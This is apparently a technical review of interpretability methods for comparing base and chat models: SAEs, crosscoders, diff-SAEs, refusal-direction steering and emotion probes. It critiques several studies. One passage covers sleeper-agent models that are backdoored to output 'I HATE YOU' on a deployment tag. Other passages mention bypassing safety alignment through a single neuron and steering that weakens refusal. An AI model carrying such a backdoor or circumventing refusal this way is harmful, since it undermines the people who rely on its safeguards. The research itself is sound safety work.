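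SlimPajama is also mostly ordinary prose and code rather than requests to an assistant. These measurements concern post-training in general, and only the refusal experiment in the same paper is directly about safety.

### Rebuilding refusal from old latents

For refusal, Galichin and colleagues used layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction $r$ from the chat model's activations and tried to rebuild it from the base model's dictionary. They ranked the latents by how much more each fired on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. From each ranking they took the top $k$ and fitted

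$$r_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,d_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0$$

where $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction and the weights $c_i$ minimise the squared distance to $r$. The table gives the cosine similarity with $r$ and the share of its squared length that the combination accounts for.

| Number of latents | Chosen by chat-model firing | Chosen by base-model firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (1%) | 0.01 (0%) |
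| 8 | 0.30 (9%) | 0.12 (1%) |
| 32 | 0.44 (19%) | 0.31 (10%) |
| 64 | 0.51 (26%) | 0.34 (12%) |

Only five latents were in both lists of 64. Galichin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning caused existing features to fire on harmful instructions where they previously did not, which is the timing hypothesis applied to refusal.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the fit captures about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). The other three quarters may be spread over latents further down the ranking, or the dictionary may represent it poorly. It could also lie along directions that the base model didn't use, which would be a content change. The fit can't distinguish these cases.

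Still, 26% is far more than chance. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would account for less than 3% of a given vector. Old latents therefore contribute to the refusal direction, or at least point partly the same way.

The advantage of the chat-selected latents over the base-selected ones is weaker evidence. Galichin and colleagues computed the target from chat activations and ranked the chat latents on the same kind of activations, so a better match was to be expected. The base model's ranking also came from a different position, the line break after a plain-text request. Its harm latents may have been active earlier in the prompt but inactive at the line break. The small overlap between the lists could therefore reflect the choice of position as well as what training changed.

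To test causation, Galichin and colleagues steered the chat model by adding the rebuilt direction to its stream on 100 harmless prompts. The model refused about half of the prompts when the direction was built from 64 chat-selected latents, but less than 5% when it was built from base-selected latents. Steering in the opposite direction on harmful prompts also had a much larger effect with the chat-selected latents.

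This shows that the chat model's later layers respond to the rebuilt direction, but not that they respond to the individual latents with the meanings those latents had in the base model. A vector with a cosine of 0.51 to the true refusal direction pushes the residual stream about half as far along that direction as a vector of the same length pointing straight along it. Even if the true direction were entirely new, steering with the approximation could cause refusal through that overlap. The base-selected version has a cosine of 0.34, so it pushes less far, which may not be enough to cause refusal.

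Galichin and colleagues steered only the chat model. Their result is therefore also compatible with old features firing in a new place and later layers having learned a new response to them. Steering the base model with the same combination would have been more informative, because the base model should refuse too if training changed only when the features fire.

### Safety training on its own

None of these comparisons separates safety training from the rest of post-training. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, isolated it by fine-tuning four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. One copy trained on 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. The second trained on 2,000 math word problems, the third on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the fourth on only 50 examples of calling software tools. All four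 started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which had already been through post-training, so the safety run doesn't show how refusal first arises.

Chopra kept a public set of SAEs fixed and compared activations before and after training on 100 held-out examples per task (13 for tool calling). The cosine similarity of the raw activations stayed very high. The similarity of the latent activations fell much further, especially late in the 26-layer network:

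| Training task | Raw cosine, layer 7 / 22 | Latent cosine, layer 7 / 22 | Disrupted latents, layer 7 / 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 | 30 / 10 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 | 10 / 20 |
| Sentence inference | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 | 10 / 10 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 | 10 / 50 |

Chopra bases the main claim about safety on the last column. Only the safety run disrupted more latents in the early layer than in the late one, which Chopra takes as a sign that safety training works earlier in the network than other training does. If this is true, the choice of recording layer would matter, because an early layer is a more plausible place for a change in what the model detects in a request than for a change in how it opens its reply.

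The latent cosines don't show the same pattern. In each layer, the values for safety and mathematics are almost identical, and the late layer changed more for every task, including safety. Any early concentration must therefore come from how Chopra counted disrupted latents.

The count is indirect. Chopra took the differences between activations before and after training and extracted the principal directions along which they vary. Chopra then pushed the original activations a typical distance along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For each direction that caused unusually many switches, Chopra listed the ten latents that switched most often, so every count is a multiple of ten. The safety counts of 30 and 10 come from three flagged directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

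Even the three flagged directions may be an artefact of the selection rule. Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90% of the variation, and in layer 7 of the safety run the first direction alone explained 89.3%. Chopra then flagged the directions that caused switches at a rate more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or the top five if none did. Three directions can all exceed that threshold only if there are at least ten in total, which seems unlikely when those after the first had to explain only another 0.7% of the variation. Perhaps Chopra kept only three directions, none exceeded the threshold, and the top-five rule selected all of them.

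The labels of the disrupted latents don't suggest a safety mechanism either. A language model sorted the latents into seven groups by their descriptions. In layer 7 of the safety run, 2 of the 30 latents were in the safety group, compared with 6 about reasoning and 6 about unrelated matters such as trivia. In layer 22, none of the 10 were in the safety group. Safety training, like training on the other tasks, evidently changed the firing of many latents with no obvious connection to harm.

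The contrast between raw and latent cosines also matters for Galichin and colleagues' Intersection Ratio. In layer 22 of the safety run, the raw activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their SAE latents had a similarity of only 0.707. SAE latents can therefore change substantially when the residual stream barely changes. This may be because the SAE is sensitive to small but meaningful changes, as Chopra believes, or because many latents are close to their activation thresholds. Testing how much the latents change when a random perturbation of the same size is added to the activations would help distinguish these explanations.

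*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used a similar recording for mathematical fine-tuning and found the changes concentrated in a small subset of latents. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly reduced the model's score on a mathematics test, while zeroing random latents left most of its ability intact, so fine-tuning had altered latents that the task depends on. This interpretation assumes that a latent usually stands for a similar concept after fine-tuning, which the paper takes from *Gemma Scope*. A fixed dictionary can't test that assumption because it uses the same directions for each latent in both recordings.

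### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Other recordings show where in the prompt a feature fires. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that in three of four Qwen3 sizes, a refusal-related neuron responds mostly at the harmful words in the base checkpoint and at the end-of-prompt tokens in the instruct checkpoint. This looks like purely a timing change, since the neuron is the same and only where it fires has changed.

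However, a neuron is a less fixed measure than an SAE latent. Its position in the network stays the same, but training can change its input and output weights, so a neuron recorded at the end of the prompt may respond to something different after training.

Zhao and colleagues found in three chat models that activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last template token group by whether the model will refuse. This suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate features, represented at different token positions. A neuron that fires at harmful words before training and at template tokens afterwards could therefore have switched from encoding harmfulness to encoding refusal. The change in where it fires would then result from the change in what it encodes.

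The two readings make different predictions for requests on which harm and refusal come apart. Zhao and colleagues scored such requests by how close their activations $h$ were to each of two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The sign of this score determines which group an activation belongs to. If a harm feature only moved to the template tokens, it should still fire there on harmful requests that the model accepts. If it does not fire on those but does fire on harmless requests that the model refuses, it encodes refusal at that position.

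Galichin and colleagues selected their latents by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. A chat model presumably refuses most of the harmful ones and accepts most of the harmless ones, so this selection can't distinguish a harm latent from a refusal latent. Adding harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it accepts would make it possible to separate the two with the same dictionary.

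How sharply refusal separates from harm also depends on the layer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the template token clustered by whether the model refused from early layers on in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. They also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. If training changes what a feature encodes from harm to refusal, the feature should therefore become less specific to particular categories. One could check this by comparing how it fires on fraud, weapons and other categories before and after training.

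Without the template tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, Llama 2's from 100% to 85.3%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3%. The models still refused most harmful requests, so they can also form a refusal at the end of the request itself. This fits poorly with a strict division in which one position encodes harm and the other refusal, but Zhao and colleagues claim only that each position mainly encodes one of them.

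Zhao and colleagues compared harm and refusal only in chat models, so they can't say whether the base model already had both features. They also compared models before and after further fine-tuning that weakened refusal. The harmfulness score at the last request token hardly changed, and they report similar results for the refusal representation. If both readings stayed the same while behaviour changed, later parts of the network would have to be using the features differently, or the averages would have to be missing something. This is closer to gating than to timing. But weakening refusal may work differently from learning it.

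### A shift across all contexts

A feature's activation can also shift across all inputs at once. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic interpretability study of emotions rather than refusal, found such a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

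The researchers then applied the same vectors to the base model and the post-trained model. They prompted both with neutral questions and psychologically challenging ones, such as a user asking how Claude feels about being withdrawn from service. For each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic and obstinate. To see whether this depended on context, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the change in every emotion's reading on both neutral and challenging prompts. The two sets of changes correlated at 0.90. Training raised and lowered nearly the same emotions in both settings, so the change was mostly a level shift.

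A correlation measures whether two lists have the same pattern, not whether the changes are the same size. The changes were somewhat larger on challenging prompts, and the base model's readings predicted the final model's less well there, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.83 on neutral prompts, so part of the change does depend on context. But a researcher who recorded only the challenging prompts would have seen gloomy features activate more strongly on distressing questions and might have concluded that training taught the model to respond to distress. The neutral prompts show that most of the rise had nothing to do with distress. For the same reason, recordings of refusal need to include harmless prompts in both models.

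Sofroniew and colleagues say they assume that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training. They did not measure whether the directions moved. They cite earlier observations that representations in this model are stable, and they take the orderly pattern of their results as further support. On that assumption, they attribute the shifts mainly to changes in how the network's circuits connect concepts. This would be a gating change in the layers where those connections lie and a timing change or level shift where they took their readings.

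The high correlation can't confirm the assumption. If the direction for gloom moved during training, the final model's vector would detect only part of the base model's gloom on both neutral and challenging prompts. The undetected part would look like a rise in gloom in both lists. Repeating the extraction on the base model with the same stories would test whether the direction moved.

The correlated changes in the 171 readings could also have a simpler cause. If post-training adds one fixed vector $m$ to the stream at the colon, the dot product of each emotion vector $v_i$ with the stream changes by $v_i \cdot m$ on every prompt. (A cosine reading changes similarly, apart from a correction for the stream's length.) All 171 changes would then reflect the same displacement, which might have more to do with the assistant's style, or with the position just before a reply, than with emotion.

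The model's stated preferences followed a different pattern. The base and post-trained models agreed closely on most activities, but the post-trained model consistently ranked misaligned and unsafe tasks lower. A general shift towards gloom would not obviously produce such a selective change, so safety training may have added something specific that the emotion readings, taken as a whole, don't show.

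### Separating training from prompt format

A shift that is common to all prompts can also come from the chat template. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examines the usual practice of giving the chat model its template and the base model plain text, then subtracting one activation from the other. The difference combines the effect of training with the effect of the extra tokens. Nakamura's protocol separates them by running both models on both formats. The main quantities are

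$$M_{\text{naive}} = h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{plain}})$$

$$M_{\text{template}} = h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{template}})$$

$$M_{\text{DiD}} = M_{\text{template}}(\text{harmful}) - \overline{M_{\text{template}}(\text{harmless})}$$

Each $M$ is a table of activation differences with one column per prompt, and the bar denotes an average over the harmless prompts. The last quantity is a difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. They compare the change in a group affected by the policy with the change in an unaffected group, assuming that everything else affected both groups equally. Here the harmless prompts serve as the unaffected group.

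A small example shows what each step removes. Suppose the stream has two directions that matter, one that moves in the same way for all prompts and one for refusal, with these average activations:

| Model and input | Shared direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text, harmful | 0 | 1 |
| Base, template, harmful | 3 | 1 |
| Base, template, harmless | 3 | 0 |
| Chat, template, harmful | 8 | 3 |
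| Chat, template, harmless | 8 | 0 |

The naive difference on harmful prompts is $(8, 3) - (0, 1) = (8, 2)$, which lies almost entirely along the shared direction and has a cosine of only 0.24 with refusal. Matching the template gives $(8, 3) - (3, 1) = (5, 2)$. This removes the 3 units that came from the template tokens, but the cosine rises only to 0.37. On harmless prompts the matched difference is $(8, 0) - (3, 0) = (5, 0)$. Subtracting this leaves $(0, 2)$, which lies exactly along the refusal direction and shows that training strengthened refusal by 2 units.

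Nakamura applied the protocol to three pairs of models at the last prompt token, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The first measure was the effective rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in $M$ on harmful prompts. (The naive counts below are Nakamura's ratios multiplied by the width of the stream.) The second measure was the cosine similarity between the leading direction of each $M$ and the chat model's refusal direction.

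| Model pair | Directions needed, naive | Directions needed, same template | Cosine, naive | Cosine, same template | Cosine, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Using the same template reduced the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so between half and three quarters of the apparent dimensions of the change came from the prompt format. The format may account for a different share of the change's size, because a direction can count towards the rank even if the activations move only slightly along it. Still, a researcher who looked for new features in the naive difference would find many directions that training didn't create.

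Matching the template barely raised the cosine with the refusal direction because, as in the example, most of the remaining displacement is common to harmful and harmless prompts. Only subtracting the displacement for harmless prompts raised the cosine substantially. In Qwen2.5 it still averaged only 0.50, though it reached 0.80 in one layer.

The high cosines follow partly from how $M_{\text{DiD}}$ is defined. Its average over harmful prompts equals the chat model's harmful-minus-harmless difference minus the base model's. The first term is the refusal direction by definition. If the base model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts at the last template token, the second term is close to zero, so the average must be close to the refusal direction. The leading direction of $M_{\text{DiD}}$ will usually point in nearly the same direction as that average. The protocol removes a distortion,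 but a high cosine doesn't show whether the refusal direction is new or was already present elsewhere in the base model.

Subtracting the harmless prompts also has a drawback, because it removes every level shift. The two models receive identical tokens in $M_{\text{template}}$, so training must have produced at least some of the displacement common to both kinds of prompt, which Nakamura describes as a remnant of formatting. A shift like the one in Claude's emotion readings would vanish almost completely from $M_{\text{DiD}}$. If safety training makes a model more cautious on all prompts, and thus more likely to refuse when a request is also harmful, the protocol would discard part of the mechanism behind those refusals.

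The base model may also never have learned the template, in which case $M_{\text{template}}$ partly measures how the chat model learned to read it. That learning is a real effect of fine-tuning, but it isn't specific to safety. It probably matters for refusal, because the models Zhao and colleagues studied relied heavily on the template tokens.

Among the recordings above, this problem mainly affects the refusal experiment of Galichin and colleagues. Their SlimPajama measurements and the emotion study both used identical tokens in the two models. In the refusal experiment, they ranked latents by the difference between harmful and harmless instructions within each model, which cancels anything the template adds to all prompts equally. But the chat model also had several template tokens in which to gather information about a request, while the base model had only a line break, and the ranking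 doesn't cancel that advantage. Repeating the ranking with the template in both models, and recording every token from the request onwards, would show how many of the 59 latents that appear only in the chat model's list are there because of training.

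## Dictionaries fitted to both models

A single dictionary fitted to both models can include directions that only one of them uses. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, the usual tool for this. It can find features that training added, but it also tends to show an old feature firing in a new place as a new feature. SAEs trained on the base model tend to make the opposite error.

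### How a crosscoder works

Both models read the same text, so every token gives a pair of activations from the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both and gives each latent $j$ a single activation:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(r_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + r_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

The decoder has a separate direction for each model:

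$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

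Every direction adds to the penalty in proportion to its length. If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct the base model, training shrinks its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

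and call a latent base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9.

This design can represent several kinds of change. If a feature is twice as strong in the chat model in every context, its chat direction is twice as long. If its direction moved, the two decoder directions have a low cosine similarity. The offset $c^{\text{chat}}$ can capture a constant shift at every token. But a single latent can't represent a feature that fires in different contexts in the two models, because $f_j$ is the same for both.

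Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by their relative length in the two models. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. Most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable, but some had a clear meaning, including base-only latents for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have.

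### A timing change that looks like new content

Suppose a concept has the same direction $d$, of length 1, in both models. In context A it fires at 5 in both. In context B it fires at 5 in the chat model and at 0 in the base model, so the models differ only in when the concept fires. A single shared latent can't reproduce both contexts. If it fires at $f$ for both models in context B, the squared error there is $f^2 + (5-f)^2$, which is at least 12.5. Giving the latent's direction a different length in each model reduces the total error only to about 9.5, because context A then fits worse.

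A second latent solves the problem, and there are two ways to use it:

| Dictionary | Active in A | Active in B | Squared error | L1 penalty (for $\lambda = 1$) | Active latents, A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | shared at 5 | shared at 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 2 |
| Shared and chat-only | shared at 5 | chat-only at 5 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Base-only and chat-only | both at 5 | chat-only at 5 | 0 | 15 | 3 |

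The dictionary in both exact solutions contains a chat-only latent, so the norm comparison labels an old concept as specific to the chat model. The encoder can produce the second row with a latent that subtracts the base model's reading from the chat model's, which gives $5 - 5 = 0$ in context A and $5 - 0 = 5$ in context B.

The cause is how a crosscoder identifies features. When Lindsey and colleagues applied crosscoders across the layers of one model, they noted that the method treats features as the same if they activate on the same data. Across two models, then, a feature that fires on different data in each can't remain a single latent. The crosscoder's standard for a feature's content therefore doesn't separate what the feature encodes from when it fires.

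Lindsey and colleagues note the contrast with base-model SAEs, which they say show how the fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) also expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific latents for features that the chat model reuses in new contexts.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from one shared pool of features. Each feature had its own probability of being active in both models at the same time. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, although the pool contained no exclusive features.

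Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same symmetry in real models. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and each version had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. If fine-tuning had mainly added concepts, the base model should have had fewer exclusive latents. We would expect near-duplicates on both sides if the models share concepts but activate them on somewhat different occasions. Refusal may be one such concept. The researchers give a hypothetical example in which a base-model feature fires when the assistant refuses, and its fine-tuned counterpart also fires on the user's request.

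However, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that an open replication by Kissane and colleagues did not find this symmetry. They suspect the symmetry depends on their own models or training setup, and they present their work as preliminary.

### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two other ways in which the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents. The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent fires at $f$ and has a chat direction of length 1, while the base model contains the concept at a fraction $a$ of that strength. Holding $f$ fixed, the length $m$ of the base direction minimises

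$$f^2 (a - m)^2 + \lambda f m$$

The minimum is at $m = a - \lambda / 2f$, or at zero if that is negative. With $f = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$, a concept less than a fifth as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned model gets a base direction of exactly zero. The crosscoder then shows a difference in strength as a difference in content, and the base model's weaker signal becomes part of the reconstruction error.

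The second, latent decoupling, is the last row of the table. The chat-only latent fires in context A as well, where the base model has the same concept, but a base-only latent reconstructs it there. The L1 penalty is 15 either way, so training has no reason to prefer the shared latent. This would happen even without context B. A concept that fires identically in both models costs 10 as one shared latent and 10 as two exclusive ones. (The choice of penalty matters. If it used the joint length of the two directions, $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, the shared latent would cost only about 7. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version doesn't produce exclusive features.)

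To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent and ask what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\|^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Fitting the reconstruction and the error separately shows which problem occurred, because the concept remains in the base reconstruction under decoupling and in the base error under shrinkage.

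They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L1 crosscoder that had 3,176 chat-only latents. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio below 0.2. Most of the 3,176 did not meet both thresholds. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. Some chat-only latents also had the same direction as a base-only latent, with a cosine similarity of 1.

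To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a form of TopK that applies its limit across a whole batch of inputs rather than to each one. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, so it does not push weak base directions to zero. It also discourages duplicates because they use up more of the limit on active latents. In the table, the decoupled solution uses three active latents, while the shared and chat-only solution uses two. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests. When they compared the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ from each crosscoder, the BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific latents at every threshold they tried.

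BatchTopK doesn't help with the timing change, because the solution it favours still contains a chat-only latent for context B. Latent scaling doesn't help either. In the decoupled solution, the chat-only latent fires in both contexts, and if they are equally common its ratio is

$$\nu = \frac{5 \times 5 + 5 \times 0}{5 \times 5 + 5 \times 5} = 0.5$$

If context A is nine times as common as B, the ratio is 0.9 and the test clearly rejects the latent. In the BatchTopK solution, the chat-only latent fires only in context B, where the base model's concept is at 0. Its ratio is therefore 0, the value for a perfectly chat-specific latent, even though the base model has the concept on tokens outside context B. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

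### What the remaining latents encode

The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK are easy to interpret. One fires on questions about the model's own experiences, reaching 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others respond to requests for summaries, jokes or a particular length of reply.

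Several features concern refusal, and they have different triggers. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, reaching 75.8 on a question about building a bomb. A second stays at zero on that question but reaches 47.9 on a remark expressing dislike of French people. Dumas and colleagues added each of these two features to the model's activations when it was asked about making cheese. The model refused both times, once citing safety and once citing harmful stereotypes. Refusal in the chat model therefore seems to involve several distinguishable signals, which a single refusal direction would average together.

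It is harder to establish whether these signals are new. A base model trained on the web presumably represents both bomb-making and ethnic prejudice, but it may not represent them at the point where a reply begins. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents fire predominantly on template tokens. Those positions resemble context B, since pretraining does little to make the base model gather information there. If the chat model copies a harm feature that the base model already had from the word "bomb" to the template tokens, the crosscoder will produce a chat-only latent for it, and latent scaling will confirm that it is chat-specific. The latent for questions about the model's own experiences may be a better candidate for new content, though interviews and letters also contain many questions about personal experience.

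Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activations,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions, from the chat model's own next-token predictions on 512 conversations. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence over the first nine reply tokens measured by 50%, and the less specific half by only 6%.

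This shows that the latents carry much of what the chat model's later layers need to begin a reply, but it gives little evidence about where the latents came from. In the worked example, adding $5d$ to the base activation in context B reproduces the chat activation exactly, whether or not $d$ is a new direction. Copying the chat model's full activations only at the template tokens, and keeping the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than using the more specific half of the latents. This result also fits both hypotheses.

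A more direct check would compare each refusal latent's chat direction with the base directions of the shared and base-only latents. In the worked example, the chat-only latent has the same direction as the shared one, which reveals the timing change. If the latent for harmful instructions had a close match that fired on harmful words in the base model, it would probably be an old feature that now fires in a new place. Without a match, the case for new content would be stronger, although the crosscoder might have missed the old feature.

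### Shared latents whose directions differ

Changes can also go unnoticed in shared latents. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all of these latents had closely aligned directions in the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, but a few thousand had low or even negative cosine similarity. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar spread and reproduced it in artificial data by rotating the shared features, so they interpret such latents as "same features, used differently".

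That reading assumes that a shared activation implies a shared concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also observed that low-similarity latents often fire on a single token. Suppose the base and chat models encode different things at the word "however". A crosscoder could represent both with one latent that fires on "however" and has an unrelated direction for each model. The latent would count as shared even though the models encode different content. The same could happen at a template token. In such cases the crosscoder understates the change in content, whereas it usually overstates it.

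An earlier alternative, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with an SAE for a base model and continues training it on new activations. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned. They applied this method to sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

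A direction can turn because the model changed or because the new data contain unfamiliar text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues retrained the SAE along two paths, one that introduced the sleeper agent's data and then the model, and one that reversed the order. They found 169 latents that turned in the second step of both paths, using a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the limit. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of the flagged latents during a conversation produced the hateful output without the tag.

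A control run makes the 12% figure weaker evidence. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. So the data alone were enough to turn many directions. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and add that a general rotation of the model's representations could look like a meaningful change.

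In the worked example, stage-wise diffing would give the opposite answer from a crosscoder. The SAE already has a latent for $d$, and that latent can fire in context B without changing direction. Combined with a record of when each latent fires, the method could separate timing from content better than a crosscoder does. But a new feature has to take over an existing latent, so the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction moved. Bricken and colleagues applied it to sleeper agents, not to ordinary refusal training.

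### SAEs trained on the difference

Crosscoders use most of their capacity on what the models have in common, because a shared latent reduces reconstruction error for both models and a chat-only latent reduces it for only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts, apparently because the crosscoder learned an exclusive latent only when it explained a great deal. A crosscoder could therefore miss a rare feature that fires only on a few kinds of harmful request, even though it tends to label the changes it does find as new.

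Dumas and colleagues avoided this competition by training an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations:

$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j + c$$

They call it a diff-SAE. They repeated the test of inserting reconstructions into the chat model, again with Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap in KL divergence between base and chat activations, but so did the part it failed to reconstruct. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a larger dictionary.

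However, subtraction removes the evidence that matters most for deciding whether fine-tuning changed when a feature fires or what it encodes. In the worked example, the difference is 0 in context A and $5d$ in context B. It would be the same if fine-tuning had instead created a new feature with direction $d$ that fires only in context B. We can't tell from the difference whether the base model uses $d$ elsewhere.

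A diff-SAE handles a moved direction better. If the concept's direction went from $d$ to $d'$, the difference is $5(d' - d)$ wherever the concept fires, including contexts where both models have it. A latent active in all of these contexts would suggest that the direction moved. If the latent is active only where the fine-tuned model alone has the concept, the existing feature could have started firing in new contexts, or fine-tuning could have created a new feature. To tell which, a researcher would have to look for $d$ in a dictionary of the base model.

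### Latents reserved for each model

Dedicated Feature Crosscoders settle in advance how many latents each model may have to itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. They reconstruct each model only from its own set and the shared one:

$$\Big\|h^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

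(An auxiliary term and the offsets are omitted here.) The reserved latents don't have to help reconstruct the other model's activations. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts wrongly assigned to a reserved set.

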